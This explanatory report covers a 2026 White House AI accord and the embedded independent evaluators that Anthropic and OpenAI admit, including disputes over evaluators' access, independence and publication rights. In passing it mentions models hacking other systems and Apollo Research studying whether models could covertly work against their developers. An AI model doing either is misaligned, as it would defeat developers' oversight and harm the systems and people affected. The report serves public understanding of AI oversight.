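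Each company promised controls to monitor its models' capabilities and stop the models from hacking other systems. The accord calls for an internal team to check those controls, an independent auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. It sets no limit on compute.

The accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Under the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". Each company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed.

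The signatories left standards for later, agreeing to meet to establish "standards and best practices". They also said that it might make sense to put the steps into law as the technology develops. A federal Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by early February 2027.

A standard for auditors would be hard to write now. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that neither the AI companies nor their evaluators think the science is good enough to ensure that models always behave as intended. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to learn much from a test beyond the specific setting where it was run.

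#### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside an AI company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to admit them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would also admit them, with "employee-like access".

Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to lead the work. The evaluators are supposed to watch models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

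On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers proposed minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They said AI companies shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now, but wants the money to come from pooled or government sources eventually.

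The right to publish has been harder to settle. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but didn't seek to approve whole reports.

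OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented these as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. Their assignments differ considerably:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful actions.
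- Transluce will examine the quality of some of OpenAI's own safety tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. Here, attesting only means vouching for the finding in the everyday sense.

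Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI responded that no standards existed for embedded evaluations and that assessors could ask to speak to people it hadn't approved in advance (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

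An agreed definition of "employee-like access" would make this dispute easier to resolve. It could list the systems evaluators may use, the staff they may interview and the findings they may publish. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* already lists what an assessment should disclose, including the system tested, the methods and resources used, and the checks on the results.

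The lack of a standard doesn't fully explain the gap between Altman's promise and the agreements. In October, METR had described the access that independent researchers would ideally have, including training code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would use. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. OpenAI therefore had a written proposal to work from, even without a standard.
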